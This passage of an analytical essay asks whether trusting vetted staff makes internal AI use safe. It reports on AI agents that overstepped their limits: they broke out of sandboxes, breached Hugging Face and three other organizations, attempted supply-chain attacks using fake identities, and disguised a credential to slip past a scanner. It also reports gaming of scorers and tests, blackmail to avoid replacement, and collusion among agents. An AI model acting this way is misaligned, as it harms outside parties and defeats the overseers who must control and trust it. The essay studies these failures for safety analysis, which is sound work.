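The trial is weaker evidence of no effect than it first appears. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of people with AI to finish the core tasks, and 12% of those without. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. The results therefore leave room for a modest benefit but make a very large one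 unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

People who used AI heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used it little, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognize a wrong or incomplete answer, whereas experts can judge what a model tells them and ask better questions. If so, the trial is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with the same models. But they didn't test any experts, so their explanation is a hypothesis.

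### Novices and virologists on paper

AI helped novices much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people without biology expertise on difficult problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

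The comparison with experts was somewhat unequal, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. It shows that AI can bring a novice up to an expert's level on written questions, but it did not test what experts can do with AI. Novices using AI often scored lower than the models did alone.

Tests comparing models with virologists give similar results. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the virologists' own specialties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 56%, compared with an expert average of 22.1%.

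These results don't contradict the laboratory trial, because a model can answer questions about an experiment without giving a beginner the practical skill to carry it out. But expert knowledge has become easy to obtain, which weakens any assumption that a person's training limits what they can find out.

### Experienced programmers and other workers

Early evidence from experienced programmers didn't suggest that experts gain much from AI. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced developers choose 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Their mistake also counts a little against the idea that experts know what a model is good for.

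METR (2026) has since published an update based on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect.

METR considers the new estimates unreliable and probably too low. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task took. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had withheld tasks they wanted to do with it. The trial therefore missed some of the keenest users of AI, who are probably the people most like staff at an AI company.

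Studies of other jobs have found larger gains for less skilled workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported in 2023 that customer-support agents with an AI assistant solved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices solved 34% more, while the most experienced agents benefited little. In an experiment with 758 management consultants, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI improved the work of below-average performers by 43% and the work of the others by 17%. On a task chosen because the model did it badly, consultants with AI were less likely to get the right answer than those without it.

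The participants in these studies were all doing honest work with released models. The studies measured speed or quality, but the question about a malicious insider is whether AI lets that person succeed at something they would otherwise fail to do.

### Larger gains for novices, higher totals for experts

A novice can gain proportionally more from AI than an expert while the expert still ends up far ahead. These results therefore don't show that giving expert staff a stronger model adds little danger, though a defender of the argument could read them that way because the experts gain little. The figures in this table are invented.

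| Person | Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Multiple | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 4% | 4 | 3 percentage points |
| Expert | 30% | 60% | 2 | 30 percentage points |

AI quadruples the novice's chance of success and only doubles the expert's, but it raises the expert's chance by ten times as many percentage points. An expert with AI is still 15 times as likely to succeed as a novice with AI. An expert may also choose a more damaging target, and risk depends on severity as well as likelihood.

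For the trusted-insider argument, the last column matters more than the multiple. If experts and novices are equally likely to turn malicious, a small group of experts can pose more risk than a larger group of novices. The best defense of the argument is that the experts are much less likely to turn malicious, so the argument again depends on vetting and accountability.

The pattern in the table need not always hold. If a model can do a task better alone than with any human help, the user's expertise no longer matters and only access to the model does.

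### Trained biologists with an unreleased model

The closest public evidence on experts using internal models comes from tests that developers run before deciding whether to release a model. Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctoral-level training, but no weapons expertise, 16 hours each to write a full plan for a difficult, published laboratory procedure. Graders checked the plans for 18 kinds of mistake, any of which would have made the procedure fail.

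Twelve biologists using a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these mistakes, compared with 6.6 for ten who used the older Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete plan. The model working alone averaged 4.0 mistakes, slightly fewer than the biologists it helped. Involving a trained biologist therefore didn't measurably improve results on this task, although the groups were small.

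Expertise mattered more in Anthropic's other tests of the model. None of ten similar biologists wrote a plan for a catastrophic scenario that graders considered both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, but specialists in virology or weapons defense consistently reached largely feasible scenarios. The company described the model as a "force-multiplier", meaning it increases abilities its user already has.

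Specialists can reach credible plans without AI, so Anthropic judged the model by how much it added. The median specialist gave it 2 out of 4, a score meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave the top score. Several said it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this might be an illusion, because people struggle to recognize errors outside their own field.

Anthropic's assessment became more worrying with Mythos 5 in June 2026. The company said that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model fell just short of replacing the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, but it was much less sure of this than it had been with earlier models.

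Two of its tests gave different results on how much expertise matters. In chemistry, the model was more useful to people with more knowledge and prompting skill, although non-experts also benefited. In a defensive exercise on a crop disease, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with someone skilled at using AI models. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggests that the model made up for the missing specialty. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

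Six teams are too few for firm conclusions, and the time saved is an estimate because no team worked without AI. Anthropic also couldn't test in a laboratory whether the designs from its evaluations would work. The reviewers found serious errors, including some that would have been catastrophic if missed. Catching such errors takes expertise, which would help a malicious project in the same way it protects an honest one.

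Few employees acting alone are "well-resourced", with a laboratory, a team and months of free time, so Anthropic's statement doesn't imply that one angry engineer could build a weapon. But a government that recruited the engineer could supply the laboratory, team and time. The engineer would only need to share the model's output, not copy its weights.

### What helpful-only models add

Much of the danger from expert insiders depends on which version of a model they can use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says that helpful-only versions substantially increase the potential for misuse. It asks developers to report whether their models refuse clearly harmful requests even from authorized staff. Helpful-only models mostly don't, because they are designed not to refuse. However, Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only Mythos 5 considered refusing, or underperformed, on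 a small fraction of biology tasks, so training may not remove all refusals.

No public trial has compared what similar groups can do with a helpful-only model and with the ordinary version. The difference may have been small for the mid-2025 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. But the participants were answering test questions, and the models might have refused more often if asked for help with an attack.

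The difference has probably grown since then. In June 2026 Anthropic released the model behind Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters for biology and hacking. In the company's apps, a question that triggers a filter goes to an older model. Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners. In September Anthropic released the next version in the same two forms, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Better public filters can make the public safer while increasing the relative advantage of insiders who have access to an unfiltered version.

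### AI staff are experts in AI

The argument's third premise, that users are experts, is true of most researchers at a frontier developer, but their expertise is in AI. They can judge whether a model has written bad training code, but most are no better qualified than anyone else to judge whether its advice on virology is dangerous or wrong. Their expertise protects mainly against mistakes in their own field, and it would also help them sabotage a training run or remove a model's safety training.

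In other fields, a capable model may supply the missing knowledge. AI staff resemble some of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who knew little biology but had experience testing language models. Anthropic reports that getting the best scientific work from its models still takes substantial expertise both in the science and in using AI. An AI researcher already has expertise in using AI. The crop disease exercise shows what teams with both kinds of expertise can do, but every team included a trained biologist, so it didn't test an AI engineer working without one.

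An earlier calculation divided the chance of betrayal into motive, skill and opportunity. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 employee in 1,000 has a motive to cause serious biological harm, 1 in 100 of those has the skill, and one attempt in five gets past the company's controls. The yearly chance is then 1 in 500,000 per person, or about 1% for a staff of 5,300. If a new model gives the skill to 1 in 10 of those with a motive, the yearly chance for the staff rises to about 10%.

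The laboratory trial suggests that such a jump is unlikely for physical work with mid-2025 models, where practical skill is still an obstacle. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself.

### The missing experiment

No public experiment appears to have measured what expert insiders can do with unreleased models. Anthropic came closest when it gave biologists a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview, but it doesn't describe them as employees, and they weren't experts in AI. METR tested experts, but on ordinary work with released tools. Hong and colleagues turned the filters off, but tested novices.

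A developer could fill much of this gap by asking willing employees to attempt harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, randomly giving half of them the best public model and half the helpful-only internal one. Independent graders would compare the results, separately for tasks inside and outside each person's field. Comparing two models would also avoid METR's difficulty in finding people who will work without AI.

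*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* calls for something similar, controlled experiments on whether internal models give experts more help than public ones in biology, chemistry and hacking. It advises developers to give most evidence about insider threats to regulators confidentially, so a company could have run such an experiment without outsiders knowing. The experiment would still not test how an expert's knowledge of the company's monitoring affects misuse. To measure that, the developer would have to let some of its own staff try to get forbidden but harmless requests past the people and systems that watch them.

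## Controlled tests of models given harmless tasks

Researchers have also given models harmless tasks and recorded what the models did to complete them. The results are relevant to an assumption behind step 6 of the trusted-insider argument, that misuse by staff is the main way internal use could cause harm.

### The user sets the task, the model chooses the steps

When an engineer asks a chatbot a question, the engineer decides what to do with the answer, so the engineer's good character limits the harm. An AI agent asked to repair a failing program carries out the steps itself. It may run hundreds of commands over several hours, and the engineer may see few of them. One command might use a password the agent found in a colleague's file. Vetting helps predict which tasks a person will set, but the steps the agent takes depend on how the developer trained the model, what the model can reach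 and how hard the task is.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after stories in which a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of Mythos Preview, covers only harm that the model might cause by its own actions, not deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was probably its best-aligned model so far. It still rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" because the model was more capable and staff were letting it work more independently. The risk could therefore rise even if staff were as honest as before.

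### The case for treating models as insiders

Apollo Research's June 2026 memorandum, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, uses the US government's definition of insider risk, under which an insider needs only to have authorized access and cause harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". Apollo argues that models now meet both conditions. They work on classified US networks, and in tests they have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights. But most government rules on insider risk refer to a "person" or "personnel", so they may not cover models. Apollo wants agencies to adapt the checks they use for cleared staff by testing models under pressure before giving them access, monitoring them continuously and setting rules for withdrawing access.

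Apollo's claim that human and AI insiders are "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far, because a company has powers over a model that it doesn't have over an employee. It can record the model's every command, put it through the same temptation hundreds of times with one detail changed, and return to an earlier version if the new one misbehaves.

Other differences make models harder to manage. The argument's fourth premise relies on the threat of dismissal or prison, which doesn't work on a model as it does on a person. Copies of a model also share its faults. Robert Hanssen's colleagues could carry on working after the FBI arrested him, but if Anthropic found a serious fault in the model behind most of its 30,000 agents, it might have to stop much of its engineering.

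### Tests in invented companies

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company. Each model had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In another version, models leaked confidential designs to a competitor.

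When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, most models never blackmailed or leaked, though a few still did in 1% to 4% of runs. Direct instructions against such conduct cut Opus 4's blackmail rate to 37%. The researchers had closed off milder options, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in a real office. Anthropic knew of no real case at the time. It has since attributed the blackmail to habits that Claude models picked up from text early in training and that later training did not remove. If so, the cause existed before any user gave the model a task.

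Francesca Gomez reused the blackmail scenario in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (October 2025), with ten models and 66,600 runs. Without any protection, the models blackmailed the executive in 38.7% of runs on average. The rate fell to 1.2% when the model could report its concern through a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Gomez adapted this measure from those employers use to prevent sabotage by aggrieved staff, so her result supports Apollo's view that some protections against human insiders also work on models.

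In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a study of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, for example by breaking a rule and hiding it. Across 26 tests, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of runs and its smaller o4-mini in 8.7%. After the researchers trained both models to recall and apply written rules against such conduct before acting, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%, though a few serious failures remained. The trained models also wrote more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

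### 122 runs with a live internet connection

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, saw some of the most serious examples of misconduct so far in tests that were not meant to provoke it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into a simulated network, for instance to find a protected piece of data. The staff had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had left the internet connected so that the agents could download tools.

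In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. It proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

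The government specialists who set the task had no wish to hurt the project, but their good intentions did not stop the agent, and their expertise did not prevent mistakes. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Some faulty prompts made the task look impossible by permitted means, but in other runs agents went outside the limits even though they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

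AISI's counts imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did not do so in any of their 44 runs. These rates are rough because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier one had left online, which made misconduct easier for them.

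Trustworthy people limited the damage, as a defender of the trusted-insider argument can point out. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour, and a careful maintainer blocked the code. But these people helped by watching for trouble, while the argument is about the people who use the model. AISI also admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

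### Mythos 5 could recognize the harm and still attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the worst case for AISI. A model on a long task periodically condenses its work into notes and continues from them. The researchers inserted into those notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue. Another AI model simulated the internet so that nobody could be harmed.

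With all 16 pieces of evidence in its notes, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25. When asked directly, it usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they gave the right answer when asked. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question, and only three models showed a clear gap when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

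Before leaving an agent to work overnight, an expert engineer might reasonably ask it whether a plan would hurt anyone. These tests weaken that check, because a correct answer did not predict what the model would do.

Reading the model's written reasoning might not help much either, because Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human programmers' projects also contain one. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was wrong, though they say their evidence for this cause is indirect.

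### How the rates vary between models

AISI also tested whether other models would do the same. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) used 100 invented hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be open by accident. AI models simulated every response. The most serious outcome was an attempt to deliver malicious code to a project outside the exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, made such an attempt in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

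Järviniemi and colleagues later ran the exercises with eight models and got slightly higher figures for Astra and Sol. They also examined why each model stopped when it did not complete an attack.

| Model | Runs | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
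| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it ran into obstacles, and a more capable model might get past them. In a separate AISI test, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). The network had no human defenders, and the models' safeguards were off.

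Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs. If those runs were independent, its true attack rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is larger than that because the runs repeated the same 100 scenarios. A developer would need about three million runs without an attack to show a rate below one in a million.

Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 (8%). This is good evidence for the third premise of the trusted-insider argument, since an expert is more likely than a novice to write that sentence, but the added sentence did not eliminate the attempts.

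Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs in those scenarios. An automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgment, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A human supervisor would probably have refused, so these results apply more to unsupervised agents than to agents an engineer is watching closely.

### Objections to the tests

AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled the filters, so the programmer Simon Willison thought it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets. Souly and colleagues agree that OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of what Astra did. This is a strong objection to applying the results to the public, who get the model with its filters. The objection is weaker for internal use, because developers often let their own staff use models with fewer safeguards.

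Anthropic's researchers contrived scenarios that forced a choice between failure and harm, and Souly and colleagues contrived ones they thought likely to bring out the behavior. An employer therefore cannot use either set of rates to estimate how often an ordinary agent will misbehave. But AISI's July runs were routine tests of hacking skill on a hard task, not designed to produce misconduct, and the target was a real person.

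Models can behave worse or better when they recognize a test. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack because nothing seems to be at stake. In Järviniemi and colleagues' runs, Astra concluded in its reasoning 89% of the time that the responses it received were fabricated. A model may also behave better because it recognizes that its conduct is being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs in which it had concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs in which it had concluded that it was a test. Anthropic's newer models remarked much more often than Mythos 5 that AISI might be testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement in the table was real.

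AISI replies that a model can wrongly conclude it is in a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated. In the replays, some of its reasons were plainly false, and Astra once took a string of characters for a fake because it miscounted them. Models sometimes make this mistake at work too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. If this belief sometimes leads a model to ignore a rule, the mistake matters in internal use as well as in tests.

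### Evidence closer to ordinary work

Defenders of the claim can point to OpenAI's own tests. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions or deleting data, in realistic browsing and office environments. AISI had ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results can be right, because AISI gave the models nearly hopeless hacking problems and OpenAI gave them more ordinary work. OpenAI has a commercial interest in its result, but it has also published findings that reflect badly on Astra.

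*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, reports OpenAI figures from a simulation of 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags at severity three or higher and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a software credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a script to get around a safeguard on a live system.

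Astra's rate is about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, or 630 per million. That is far above the one seriously forbidden act per million tasks assumed earlier, though the two numbers aren't directly comparable because a serious flag may be much less severe than such an act. Still, if the simulated tasks resemble real ones, a developer running millions of tasks should expect its agents to exceed their authority regularly, whoever is using them.

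It is harder to say how often that would cause real damage, because the answer depends on the permissions staff give the agents and on whether anyone notices in time. AISI's researchers tested for one kind of misconduct, and they knew to look for it only because agents had already done it. AISI says that assessing a model fully would require finding failures that earlier models have not shown.

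## Investigations of what models did inside developers in 2026

Controlled tests can't show how models behave when a developer's staff are doing their jobs. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic described several real cases in which their models went outside their instructions, and some of those models broke into other organizations' systems. Authorized staff had set the tasks, and there is no sign that any person ordered the harm.

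### What OpenAI's staff asked for

The most serious case was the July attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), staff were running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, staff had switched off the filters that block hacking in the public product.

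METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that each agent was instructed to use only the flaw named in its exercise. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at long tasks and collaborate with other agents. Its users were a few expert staff, as the trusted-insider argument requires, and they were presumably vetted.

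Some of the exercises were probably impossible. There were 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed with one another. The agents could install software from a shared server, and some agents with impossible exercises began using the server to look for ways to cheat.

### How 700 agents joined an attack

On July 8 one agent found that it could leave messages for others in the names of folders on the shared server. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but over the next five days about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

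Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any exercise. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answer in a forbidden way. OpenAI used no such scorer, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days working on ways to trick the scorer or tamper with their own records.

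METR concluded that the attack grew out of this effort. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and shared them. The agents were looking for data on Hugging Face that would reveal how the scorer worked. From July 11 to July 13 about 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process data in Hugging Face's live systems, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered one private repository, but nobody merged or released the change.

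METR used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It counted 97 that joined to get information about the scorer or access to it, 21 that joined to help other agents, and 25 that were following another agent's assignment or a division of labor. The accountability premise assumes that the employer knows which person gave an instruction, but in this case many of the instructions came from other agents.

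The agents often recognized that they were exceeding their authority. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found one that refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most 7% of the total. But METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Agents with a motive and an opportunity can therefore misbehave at a very high rate even when the average rate is low.

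OpenAI traced part of the behavior to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library from its outputs alone. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely later. OpenAI later reviewed the models' reasoning and found that cheating had increased during the training runs that produced the research model. Specialists had designed that training, but OpenAI says its scale makes it hard to ensure that every exercise works as intended.

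### Staff saw the warning signs

OpenAI's staff noticed a model misbehaving more than once in the weeks before the attack, but the attack still happened. This weakens the trusted-insider argument if it relies on expert staff to notice a misbehaving model and stop it.

Agents left their first request for help on the shared server on May 12. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

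By July 4 the agents had overloaded the server, and on July 5 responders discovered that agents had made themselves its administrators. OpenAI took the server offline, removed the shared login that the agents had exploited, and brought a rebuilt server online early on July 6. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server less than two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another.

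Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response, but says this is clearer in hindsight.

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 OpenAI received an alert about agents that had again taken control of part of its research systems. On July 20, nine days after the attack began, the resulting investigation linked OpenAI's models to it.

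OpenAI's account does not suggest that any of these employees were dishonest or lazy. They were probably among the people best qualified to recognize the problem, but they treated what they saw as a series of technical faults. OpenAI says misconduct by agents can take new forms that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

### A model that posted publicly against instructions

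OpenAI's other case came from limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff gave it a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and told it to post its results only to Slack. The competition's rules say to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox blocked this, so the model spent an hour finding a flaw in it and then published its method. Earlier models had given up on posting to GitHub when the sandbox blocked them.

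OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other competitors had already seen it, and six record-setting entries in a row cited it. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same competition. The damage was small because the method was for a public contest. But if an employee had published an internal result against instructions, OpenAI would probably have called it a leak.

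In a separate task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A security scanner blocked it because its code contained a login credential. The model split the credential in two so that the scanner would not recognize it, and told the user why. Even an honest user would have had no chance to object until the model had already done this.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model, used the failures to write new tests, and added a monitor that can stop a session when the sequence of actions looks wrong. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no further serious circumvention. In a replay of earlier misconduct, the monitor missed only incidents that OpenAI judged minor. In one, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments.

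OpenAI published this account on July 20, the same day it connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Monitoring seems to explain the difference in outcome. OpenAI had long monitored models' reasoning, but mainly when staff used them for coding, and much less in research work such as ExploitGym. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

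### Claude models inside three organizations

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet from a test environment involving an outside supplier and then gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

Staff had wanted the models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype, to attack invented targets. A "configuration error" had left them connected to the internet, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation. Paganini (2026) explains in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real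 Companies During Security Evaluations* that they reacted differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

The earliest of the three incidents was in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and suspended all its hacking tests the same day. It found all three incidents by July 24 and notified the organizations on July 27. Anthropic had therefore missed the first intrusion for about three months. Two of the three organizations had not noticed either, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Before the review, Anthropic would have appeared to have had no such incidents.

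Anthropic's review is unusual because it includes the number of runs checked. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and six were affected. That is about one in 23,500, or 43 per million, compared with the one forbidden act per million tasks assumed earlier for illustration. With only six cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 64,000 to one in 11,000, assuming the runs were independent. These runs were hacking exercises, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an agent writing ordinary code would break into something.

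### The incidents and their causes

| Incident | What staff asked for | What the models did | Harm | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, OpenAI | Solve hacking exercises using only the named flaws | Broke out of the sandbox and attacked a real company | Hugging Face lost credentials, private code and some data | Nine days for OpenAI to identify its own models |
| First takeover of the shared server, OpenAI | Solve hacking exercises | Made themselves administrators and overloaded the server | An outage and a rebuild at OpenAI | Nine days, despite an alert after one day |
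| Public GitHub post, OpenAI | Post results only to Slack | Found a flaw in the sandbox and published the results | OpenAI lost control of a minor research result | Not published; OpenAI withdrew the post quickly |
| Hidden credential, OpenAI | Solve a problem | Disguised a credential to get past a scanner | None reported | Not published; the model told the user |
| Three intrusions, Anthropic | Attack invented targets | Entered real organizations' systems | Three organizations | About three months for the earliest |

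Stricter vetting would probably not have prevented any of these incidents, because the staff made legitimate requests and dishonesty was not a cause. The staff's expertise and care are more relevant than their honesty.

| Cause | Where it appeared | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Training that rewarded cheating | Hugging Face attack | Better checks on what training rewards |
| Exercises that were probably impossible | Hugging Face attack, server takeover | Testing each exercise before using it |
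| Flaws in the software around the model | Hugging Face attack, server takeover, GitHub post | Several independent barriers |
| Wrong network settings | Anthropic's three intrusions | Checking that the internet was really off |
| Two conflicting sets of instructions | GitHub post | Telling the model which set took priority |
| Staff who saw a warning and let the work continue | Hugging Face attack | A rule on when to stop |

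Vetting still matters for two reasons. The public knows about these events partly because employees investigated them honestly and gave outsiders evidence, and a dishonest team could have hidden them. Also, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and a malicious insider who deliberately aimed the same research model at a hospital or a bank might have done far more damage. That is a good reason to vet the few people who can use such a model, but vetting them doesn't make the model safe when honest staff use it.

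### Were these just tests with the safeguards off?

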